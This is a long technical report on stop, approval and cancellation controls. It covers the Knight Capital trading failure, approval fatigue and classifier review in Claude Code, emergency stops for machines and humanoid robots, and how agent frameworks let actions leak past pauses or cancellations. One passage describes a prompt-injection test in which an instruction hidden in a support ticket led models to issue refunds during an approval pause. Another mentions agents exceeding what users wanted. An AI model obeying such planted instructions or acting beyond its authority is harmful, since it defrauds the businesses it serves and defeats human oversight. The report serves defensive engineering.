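On August 1, 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of its order system for about 45 minutes, which cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a reused flag had started old code. This account follows the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

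A Knight program called SMARS divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which ran when a certain flag was set to "yes" and relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, setting the flag to "yes" would start a function that didn't stop when the customer's order was filled.

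In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag. Knight began installing it in stages on July 27, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Setting the flag to "yes" now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

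If a technician has a 1% chance of missing any given server, the chance of missing at least one of eight is about 8%. Each server could send orders to the market by itself, so having more servers created more opportunities for error without adding any protection.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had received 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails were a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

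After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending new orders for customer requests it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these requests were complete, but it didn't pass this to SMARS. The fault turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault.

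Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as trading began, but they couldn't quickly find the source because the account holding them also collected positions from elsewhere. The account's $2 million limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The monitoring program didn't display limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system from the market.

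The technicians therefore looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well. Turning off the flag first would have prevented this. Returning to an earlier version is a common remedy for faulty software, but it is safe only if that version is safe with the switches in their current positions.

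The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the incident. It also criticised the lack of controls at the last point before orders went to the market. Knight's earlier checks couldn't catch an error that arose inside SMARS, but comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones could have.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test to quote prices when the market opened on Monday, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case over the 2012 failure, the first the agency had brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

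The refund tool's check addresses these errors. It runs just before payment, and the supervisor's approval names both the server and the software version. The approval doesn't cover a server with old code, so the tool writes to the log. The shop should also give each new function a new flag and delete functions it no longer uses.

### Approvals that wear out

The shop could go further and ask a clerk to approve every refund. At 30 seconds per refund, that would take thirty clerks working eight-hour days. Even with enough staff, this kind of approval, unlike a key or a setting, becomes less reliable the more often people use it.

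The best recent figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are probably safe, so neither figure proves that users are careless. If 97% of commands deserve approval, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%.

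Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers approved or refused commands while doing coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the experimenters replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automatic classifier, a separate AI model that judges commands before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands.

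The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless. But even testers who were shown the dangerous command early approved it about 83% of the time, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, may explain some of the rest. The testers may also have been less careful because they were not risking their own files.

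Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that replaces the prompts. For these reasons, the 13.6% may not apply to engineers protecting their own systems. The fall within sessions is better evidence, because both rates come from the same artificial setting. However, testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the others.

If the 13.6% figure applied to the shop, the switch that requires approval for each refund would be wrongly "on" for about 86% of bad refunds. Adding an independent switch of that quality would reduce the chance of failure by only about 14%, whereas adding one with *p* = 0.01 would reduce it by 99%.

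People also deliberately replace repeated decisions with a permanent one, as with the tape on the robot control. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

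The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run entirely without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. The increase may reflect complacency or reasonable trust in an agent that has worked well, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

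### Asking less often

One response is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. For example, a clerk at the shop could approve a rule such as "refund any parcel the warehouse has scanned" and let the tool apply it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People evidently read plans more critically, but some of those rejections must concern style or approach, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step.

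A second approach is to rank actions by risk and reserve human review for the riskiest. Claude Code's auto mode allows reading and searching without review. It also allows changes to files within the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. Most other actions go to a classifier. Its first stage is fast and errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

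In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic. But the complete classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

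Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. This lowers *b*, the share of faults common to the agent and the classifier, but can't eliminate those faults because both still read the same ambiguous request from the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is evidence in the classifier's favor, but it isn't conclusive, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

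Ranking can fail when each action is ranked separately. Each of Saturday's 160 wrong refunds was for only $50 and would have been in the lowest tier. The shop would have to rank them by their combined value, or by some other sign that they belong together, such as all being for parcels from the same delayed courier.

A third reply is to make switches expire. The six agencies recommend expiry timers when one agent passes its authority to another, so that a permission doesn't outlast its purpose. Auto mode only partly solves the problem of standing rules, because it suspends the broadest ones while it is running and they apply again when the user leaves it. With expiry, the rules would stay off unless someone decided to restore them.

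Supervisors can learn to sign renewals without looking, as with any other approval, but an eight-hour limit reduces the number of decisions from 28,800 a day to three. Before each renewal, the shop can have the supervisor review twenty recent refunds and, on some shifts, include a fake one that is clearly wrong and that the tool can't pay. If supervisors often sign without spotting the fake, the manager knows that the third switch no longer works as a check.

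## Emergency stops on machines and robots

A machine can malfunction even when all its enabling switches are rightly on. Factories have a red emergency stop button for that case, and two international standards set detailed requirements for it. ISO 13850 covers how an emergency stop behaves, whatever kind of energy drives the machine. IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, including the parts that carry out the stop.

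### What the standards require

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop to be available at all times and to need only a single human action. The stop must override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must latch, and no start command may take effect until it is reset. The reset must only permit a restart, not start the machine. The instructions must also require staff to inspect the machine before they reset it.

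The standard also requires that nobody should have to weigh up the effects before pressing the button, so the designer has to consider them in advance. For example, an electromagnet holding a heavy workpiece may have to stay on after the motors stop, so that the workpiece doesn't come loose. Each button normally stops the whole machine, but on a line of linked machines the designer can limit it to one part if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. It must then be clear which part each button stops.

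ISO 13850 exempts handheld and hand-operated machines, and machines that an emergency stop wouldn't make safer. Someone using a power drill already has a finger on the trigger, and letting go is quicker than reaching for a separate button. An emergency stop also doesn't make a machine safer if the ordinary off switch stops it just as fast.

An emergency stop supplements guards and other safeguards but must not replace them. *E-Stop*, a guide by the safety sensor maker Leuze, gives it a low priority because a person has to trigger it. The guide also cites a standard for packaging machines under which nobody should have to walk more than 5 metres to a button. Walking 5 metres at a brisk 1.6 metres per second takes about three seconds, during which a robot arm moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel more than 4 metres.

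### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power:

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once, then coasts or brakes to a halt | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Its motors slow it down under control | Off as soon as it is stationary | Yes |
| 2 | Its motors slow it down under control | On | No |

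JVL's *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, a motor manual that summarises the standard, classes switching off the machine's main supply as a category 0 stop and says the choice between categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 is useful for a routine pause, but it leaves the motors powered, so a control fault could set them moving while someone is freeing a trapped hand.

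A machine can cut power to its motors without shutting down completely. Many electronic drives have a function called safe torque off, which blocks the current that turns the motor but leaves the drive's electronics on. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* classes this as category 0. Movement can also continue after the energy is shut off. Leuze gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which can drop under its own weight after the compressed air is shut off.

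### From the button to the motor

The machine can usually run only while a current flows through the emergency stop circuit. The current passes through contacts in the button that stay closed until someone presses it, which engineers call normally closed contacts. Pressing the button opens them, and a latch keeps them open. A cut cable or a loose plug also interrupts the current and stops the machine. If the button instead had to send a current to stop the machine, a cut cable would disable the button while the machine kept running, and nobody would find out until they needed it.

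Contacts can stick together, so the button has to be "positive opening", meaning that the push itself forces them apart without relying on a spring. Many buttons also have two sets of contacts, each with its own wire to a safety relay. The relay lets the machine run only while it receives both signals. If only one disappears, the relay stops the machine and prevents a reset until someone has repaired the fault. A short circuit is harder to detect, because a damaged wire that touches a power supply carries current even while someone is pressing the button. To detect this, many safety relays send a different pattern of brief pulses down each wire and check that the right pattern comes back.

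The relay controls two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches placed one after the other on the motor's power line. A small current holds each contactor closed against a spring. When the relay cuts this current, the springs open both contactors, and opening either one is enough to stop the motor. A contactor can weld shut, so the relay checks that both have opened before it allows a reset. Without this check, nobody would notice the first welded contactor, because the second would still stop the motor. If the second then welded shut too, pressing the button would not stop the motor.

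According to Leuze, an emergency stop should reach at least performance level c, on a scale from a to e that grades how rarely a safety function fails dangerously. A single wire may be enough to reach level c. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite an example from their employer, Siemens, that reaches level e with two monitored contactors. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous operation.

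That figure comes from component data and assumptions about how the components fail, and it varies with the calculation method. For the two contactors alone, one standard method gives 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours and another gives 7.3. The second calculation assumes that 10% of faults affect both channels, the same share as in the last column of the earlier table on enabling switches.

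### How far a machine moves after the signal

A machine moving at speed *v* doesn't slow down until the signal has reached the brakes. During this delay, *t*, it covers a distance of *v* × *t*. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it covers a further *v*²/(2*a*), so the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

An arm moving at 1.5 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 s travels 0.15 + 0.225, or about 0.38 m, and takes 0.4 s to stop. At twice the speed it would travel 1.2 m, more than three times as far, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

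The formula also shows why a category 1 stop can be safer than cutting the power immediately. If the same arm had no brakes and decelerated at 1 m/s² after the power was cut, it would travel about 1.28 m before stopping.

Designers use the stopping time to position a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one of them. Ding and colleagues give the formula from another standard, ISO 13855:

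*S* = *KT* + *C*.

Here *S* is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard, *K* is the speed of the approaching person, *T* is the total stopping time and *C* allows for how far a hand can reach through before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, *C* is 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 mm. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm stops within 0.4 s, the curtain must be at least 0.77 m from it.

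### Testing a stop that people rarely use

The safety relay finds a welded contactor only when someone uses the stop, so a fault can stay hidden for years behind a button that nobody presses. Suppose that undetected failures occur at a rate of λ per year and that staff test the stop every *T* years. The probability that it has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λ*T* just before the next one. An emergency can happen at any point in between, so the average probability that the stop fails when someone needs it is about

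λ*T*/2.

With 0.02 undetected failures a year, this gives 5% for tests every five years, 1% for yearly tests and less than 0.1% for monthly tests. Automatic monitoring also helps, by catching failures that would otherwise stay undetected. If it catches 99% of them, it helps as much as testing a hundred times as often.

As with enabling switches, shared faults limit how much a second channel helps. Suppose two unmonitored channels each fail at a rate of 0.02 a year, and 10% of the faults affect both. With yearly tests, the chance that both have failed when someone needs them is about 0.11%, and shared faults account for roughly nine-tenths of that.

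The formula assumes that each test covers everything from the button to the motor and that staff repair any fault immediately. If a technician presses the button and only checks that a warning lamp comes on, the contactors remain untested.

### Wireless stops and mobile robots

A mobile robot carries its own battery, so nobody can stop it by unplugging it. The stop signal often has to travel by radio, which is less reliable than a wire. Designers therefore use a heartbeat, a repeating signal that, like the current in the button circuit, must continue for the robot to keep running. If the battery in a portable stop button runs flat, the heartbeat ends and the robot stops.

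Ding and colleagues built such a system around a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that carried a small cube between two workstations. Conveyors closed off most of its 3 m by 1.5 m cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. The curtain and an emergency button were wired to a safety controller, which sent the messages over a wireless network. Each message had a sequence number and a check code so the receiver could reject old or damaged ones. The time limit for a missing message was at most 192 milliseconds.

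The team interrupted the connection by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging a network cable or stopping the safety controller. They tried each of these four methods three times, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, by the same calculation as for the rehearsals.

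A shorter time limit stops the robot sooner, but ordinary radio delays will then cause more false stops, and staff may be tempted to switch the heartbeat off. The team has not yet measured how often false stops occur. The team could use a relatively short limit because the robot stayed within range of one access point. A robot that crosses a warehouse may miss messages as it switches between access points.

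Ding and colleagues estimate that the robot takes at most about 1.1 seconds to respond when someone breaks the light curtain. The robot needs up to a second of this to halt. The estimate includes 39 milliseconds for the radio message, but if the message is lost and the robot waits the full 192 milliseconds, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

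### Robots that fall when they lose power

A wheeled robot on a level floor usually stays where it is without power, but a walking robot falls over. Its emergency stop therefore has to bring it to a balanced stand, which is possible only while its sensors, motors and balancing program work. Ding and colleagues call this problem the "fail-passive gap". In the Siemens example, two contactors with a known failure rate perform the last step of the stop, whereas the humanoid relies on the manufacturer's balancing program, which runs on an ordinary computer and has no established failure rate.

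The main advantage of an emergency stop is its independence from whatever has gone wrong. A balancing robot loses much of that advantage if pressing its external stop button only sends a request to its own software. If the balancing program is faulty, the operator has to choose between a robot that keeps moving and one that falls.

Even a working program can't always stop a walking robot at once. If one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, and braking too hard can make it fall.

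*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to predict whether a stop would succeed at a given moment. The team had a G1 humanoid robot take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. They recorded the robot's positions and movements, recreated them in a simulator and triggered a stop from each one. The network learned from the results which stops ended in a fall or a collision. The risk was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, rather than walking, because its arms could hit something as they moved to the stopping posture.

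On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail, but raised false alarms at 30% of the safe moments. The safe and unsafe labels still came from the simulator, so this wasn't a test of real stops. In simulations with higher floor friction, where the robot was more likely to trip, the network recognised only 74.7% of the unsafe moments, down from 88.8%.

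In simulation, the monitor built by Sun and colleagues recognised more than 99% of unsafe moments at its most cautious setting, but it also flagged about 38% of safe ones. They claim from the 99% figure that the monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, the second of four grades of industrial reliability. That claim is too strong to rest on a simulation with so many false alarms, and a SIL grade also has to account for failures in the computer, the sensors and the rest of the stop. Five months later, Ding and colleagues, who include three of the earlier paper's Siemens co-authors, concluded that such a monitor doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

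Another approach lets the robot's software choose between standing and falling when someone presses the button. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned stopping program with two networks that estimate whether the program will succeed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both networks have predicted success for the last five readings, or about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which makes them resist movement as it falls.

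In simulation, the team started the robot from 179,650 poses and movements taken from recordings of people. The stopping program kept it upright in 96.4% of cases. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined gradually at higher speeds. The team estimates that the robot can recover from speeds up to a limit of around 2 to 3 m/s.

In a separate simulation with movements like those in training, the networks wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.9%) and rejected about 10% of the stops that would have worked. On the recordings of people, the networks approved 18.5% of the stops that failed even when both had to agree, though this test may not have used the five-reading rule. The networks are therefore likely to be less reliable when the robot moves in unfamiliar ways.

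The team also triggered 150 stops on a real G1, choosing risky moments in five movement sequences. In the hardest sequence, 28 of 30 stops failed. In each of the three easiest, one to three of 30 failed. These results broadly match the predictions, but the team hadn't recorded the robot's posture, so it inferred the falls from the output of the same two networks. The trials therefore don't independently confirm that the networks were right.

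Long and colleagues also acknowledge that their system doesn't consider delaying a stop, even though a robot that can't stop safely now could sometimes do so if it carried on for a moment. Until such methods are more reliable, operators can limit the robot's walking speed and keep people far enough away that it can't fall on them.

### Safety standards for robots

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a new edition. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), came out in February 2025 and doesn't apply to robots made before then. The new edition includes cybersecurity requirements, which matter for emergency stops because an intruder who can change a robot's safety settings may be able to weaken its stop. SGS (2026), a testing company, reports checking a robot's access controls, communications and software updates against these requirements.

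The new edition still doesn't fully cover walking robots. According to a reader's comment on The Robot Report, the previous edition excluded robots on mobile platforms, while the new one excludes only the hazards of their moving around. The standard may therefore cover a humanoid's arms, but it doesn't cover its walking. The standards body BSI says the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't address industrial workplaces.

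ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO's *Robotics* page lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. The draft covers robots with legs or wheels that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict access.

In February 2026, Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028 (ZDNet Korea, *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, 2026). Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to specify safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That would leave room for learned stopping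 programs, but manufacturers would still need a convincing way to show that these programs achieve the required outcomes.

### What carries over to software

The shop can build its refund agent's stop on the same principles. The stop should run on a separate computer with its own login, just as a safety relay is separate from a machine's ordinary controls. It should only withhold permission to pay, so its code is short enough to check line by line. To make the stop latch, the shop can store the "stopped" setting where the agent can't change it and have the refund tool read that setting after every restart.

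Staff should also test the stop regularly while the agent is live, and confirm with the payment provider that refunds have stopped. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends testing robots by withdrawing their authorisation at random points and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. For the shop, random timing could reveal that the stop works between refunds but not during one.

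The refund agent also has a stopping distance, which is the number of refunds that go out after the clerk presses the button. If the stop takes 15 seconds to work, the agent issues five more refunds at its usual rate. If another 12 are already past the commit point and waiting with the payment provider, the total is 17 refunds, worth $850.

The main difference is that a program has no single power line. A motor can't turn without current, so opening a contactor on its supply line is certain to stop it. Switching off a server may not stop the refund agent, because a second copy may be running elsewhere or a hosting service may restart it automatically. The payment key is the closest thing the shop has to a contactor, because no copy of the agent can issue new refunds without it. But the key controls only payments, so an agent without it can still email hundreds of customers to promise refunds.

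## Pause, cancel and time-out controls in agent software

Developers don't have to build every control themselves. An agent usually runs on a framework, a software library that sends requests to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. Frameworks commonly offer ways to pause a run for approval, cancel it or end it after a time limit. These controls keep the framework from starting new work, but they often fail to stop an action already under way.

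### How a framework pauses and resumes

Developers using LangChain's LangGraph framework divide an agent's work into steps, which LangGraph runs in rounds. All the steps that are ready start together, and the next round begins when they have finished. If a customer complains about two orders, the agent can look up both at once. Other frameworks arrange parallel work differently. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, runs the tool calls from a single model reply in parallel.

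When a LangGraph step needs a person's approval, it calls a function named "interrupt", which stops the step by raising an exception. Other steps already running in the same round continue to the end, and LangGraph then starts no further rounds until someone answers. A button marked "pause" may therefore stop only one branch of the work at first, while parallel branches continue.

When a person answers a paused agent, LangGraph reruns the interrupted step from the beginning, because it saves the results of finished steps but not its position inside an unfinished one.

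### Four guarantees and six frameworks

Operators expect more than this from a pause or a cancel button. In *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026), Khan puts their expectations into four guarantees:

1. **Approval:** an action that needs approval doesn't take place until someone has decided.
2. **Rejection:** an action that someone has rejected never takes place.
3. **Resumption:** an action that took place before a pause doesn't take place again after it.
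4. **Cancellation or time-out:** once the framework has reported a run as cancelled or timed out, no further action from that run takes place.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks against these guarantees. He used short scripted programs in place of a model so each framework received the same plan every time. He decided in advance which outcomes would count as failures. He ran every test in at least three separate computing environments, and the results never differed.

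| Framework | Did a parallel action go ahead during the pause? | Did an action repeat after the pause? | Did an action land after a cancellation? | Did an action land after a time-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
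| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | The error appeared only after the action |

All five implementations that can ask for approval before an action let a parallel action run, and a later rejection could not undo it. The five represent four designs, because LangGraph.js is the JavaScript edition of LangGraph. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

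Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. Each had three to eight steps, including one approval request and one to three real actions. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the request on its own branch.

The last figure qualifies the others, because LangGraph does hold an action if the approval request comes directly before it. The leak occurs when the request is on one branch and the action on another. Khan replies that someone who requires approval before a refund expects the refund to wait, and is not thinking about how the framework schedules its steps. That expectation is reasonable, but the leak is still partly a mistake that developers can avoid once they know about it.

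### How a refund leaks

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on LangGraph and requires a clerk to approve any claim above $80. A customer claims that a lamp and a mug set arrived broken, and the agent plans two $50 refunds in the same round. The developer has put the approval request for the whole claim in the step for the lamp, believing it pauses everything.

The lamp refund step requests approval and stops. The step for the mug set has no approval request, so it sends the refund to the payment provider, which accepts it within a second. The clerk's screen now shows a paused run and a question about a $100 claim. Forty seconds later she recognises the photo from another customer's complaint and rejects the claim. The lamp refund never goes out, but the $50 refund for the mugs has already passed the commit point.

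A faster reviewer wouldn't have prevented any of the leaks Khan traced, because each action finished in the same round as the request for approval, before the framework handed control to anyone who could answer. In one demonstration, the action was a real web request, which arrived 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Varying the length of the pause from zero to two seconds made no difference.

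The shop can prevent this leak by moving the approval request to a step before both refunds. It could also run each customer's real actions one at a time, so that a wait for approval delays only that customer.

### Actions that repeat

A step might refund $50 for goods and then request a clerk's approval to add $10 for postage. When the clerk approves, LangGraph runs the step again from its first line, so the customer gets a second $50. In all of Khan's 1,000 random workflows, the step with the approval request restarted this way.

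LangChain documents that code placed before an approval request runs again when the agent resumes, and tells developers to put real actions after the request or in a separate step. A reply in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a LangChain forum thread, calls this behaviour "the contract" and not a bad practice. LangChain's *durable execution* guide also suggests wrapping each action in a "task", so that LangGraph saves the result and reuses it after the pause instead of repeating the action.

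The other three frameworks with approval requests passed this test because they keep completed work when they resume. But LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* guide explains that a step still running when the program saved its state restarts from the beginning, so developers have to make its actions safe to repeat.

A crash can make even a carefully built workflow repeat an action. If the payment provider accepts a refund but the shop's server fails before saving the result, the restarted program has no record of the refund and may send it again. Sending a unique reference with each refund can protect against this if the provider recognises and ignores a second instruction with the same reference.

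Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, recommends writing each action to a log before starting it. If the program crashes and the log contains an action without a result, the program should tell the model that the outcome is unknown and that it must check before repeating the action. A stricter version does not continue until a person has determined the outcome. The stricter version seems better for refunds, because a clerk can look up the payment in a minute and a model might skip the check.

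### Actions that land late

Cancelling a run often only requests that it stop. In Python, the language of five of the six frameworks, a tool can be written to hand back control regularly while it waits, such as for a server's reply. A cancellation stops the tool at one of those points. Three frameworks passed Khan's test with tools of this kind.

Many ordinary tools run on a separate thread, a line of execution that Python can't interrupt from outside. Khan found a case in each of the five Python frameworks where the caller saw the cancellation but the action still took effect afterwards. In LangGraph.js this happened even with tools that hand back control, because JavaScript can't interrupt such a task once it has started. Operators can't tell from the cancel button whether a tool will stop, because the button looks the same in every case.

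Joshi found the same fault in Crewroom, a desktop program Joshi built for running agents. When someone pressed the keys to cancel a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion". In all three trials, the command kept running until it finished, and the program then exited with the code for success. Three trials is a small sample, but Joshi had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in a program Joshi had built.

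Some developers document the limits of their cancel controls. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, compares the controls that several systems give operators. AutoGen, another Microsoft framework, cancels tools that hand back control and kills running code, but other tools run until they finish. A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another, tries to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success. It also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one.

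Time limits fail in more varied ways. Khan found no built-in limit for a whole run in LangGraph or the Microsoft Agent Framework, so he set one from outside, but the actions still took effect after it expired. CrewAI reported the time-out only after the overdue tool had finished, so the caller was delayed and the action was still carried out. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't allow its time limit to be set on a tool that it can't interrupt. This is the safest response because the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs.

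Late actions usually do less damage than leaks, because each one is a single action already under way. For the shop, this might be one $50 refund. But the time-out report can cause further harm, because a clerk who reads "timed out" may issue the refund by hand and pay the customer twice.

Khan also tested Temporal, which many developers would suggest as a remedy because it records completed work and resumes reliably after a failure. Temporal didn't repeat actions, but it let a parallel action through during a pause and let others through after a time-out. It stopped a cancelled tool only if the tool was sending heartbeats, because it delivers the cancellation in its reply to them. Khan doesn't count these results as broken guarantees, because Temporal's documentation doesn't rule them out.

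### How often leaks happen

The scripted tests show what the frameworks permit, but a leak occurs only if a model also proposes parallel actions. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often each put a consequential action in the same reply as a harmless look-up. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it called the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

The rate depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o proposed the risky combination in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task and never in a transfer task, whereas Claude did so in 34 transfer runs and never in the clean-up task. Three other models scored almost zero, but Khan accessed them through an intermediary service, where they made no parallel calls even when every call was harmless. Llama 3.3 scored 8% through other providers, a newer Gemini model 2% and a newer DeepSeek model zero.

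Khan next connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks that had produced the most trouble. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), an action went ahead during the pause. This happened every time a model proposed the risky combination. Khan had built the workflow with the approval request on one branch and the action on the other, and his earlier tests had already shown that LangGraph lets the action proceed in that arrangement. The 18% therefore mainly measures how often these models propose parallel calls in tasks selected for that behavior.

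Ordinary customer-service work looks safer. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude through retail and airline episodes from τ-bench, a benchmark he hadn't written. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential action also contained a harmless look-up. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 such replies, and Claude did so in none of its 19. Claude's 19 replies are too few to rule out a rate of up to 15%.

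In 45 of the 115 retail tasks, the benchmark's solution requires at least two consequential actions. Khan also wrote five tasks that each required two independent consequential actions, such as publishing software and notifying a team, and GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs.

An attacker can also cause this deliberately. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside look-ups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini never. All 121 refunds went ahead during the pause. Shops that rely on approval to catch fraudulent claims are most at risk, because the approval step would appear to be working.

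Public bug reports show that some of these faults also occur outside the laboratory. Khan found 13 direct reports, six about repeated actions, two about cancellation and five about parallel approval requests. None of those five describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding.

Khan worked alone, wrote most of the tasks and built the remedy that the results support. He has published his programs and raw results, so others can repeat the tests. The scripted results are the strongest because they don't depend on how a particular model behaves. The percentages are weaker, and many of them come from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

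### Have the frameworks changed?

None of the frameworks' makers appears to have replied publicly to the study. Khan leaves them to say whether each behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice. LangGraph's maintainers had already acknowledged a related problem with simultaneous approval requests. In January 2026 they closed three bugs in this area and merged a partial fix, but the request for a general solution was still open when Khan wrote.

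In November 2026, LangChain's guide still said that the interrupt function pauses "graph execution". It explained how to respond to several branches waiting for approval, but didn't warn that a branch with no approval request keeps running. A forum reply in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow* likewise tells users that a single run can't be partially paused, which is true only after the current round ends. *Airlock* covers a later LangGraph version than Khan's live tests and still notes that a tool call may have started before a cancellation takes effect.

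A complete fix is awkward for a framework. It has to either make every real action in a round wait for the decision, which loses some of the speed of parallel work, or check each action against the pending decisions just before the action takes effect. Khan puts this check in a separate program so that operators don't have to wait for each framework to change.

### A gate outside the framework

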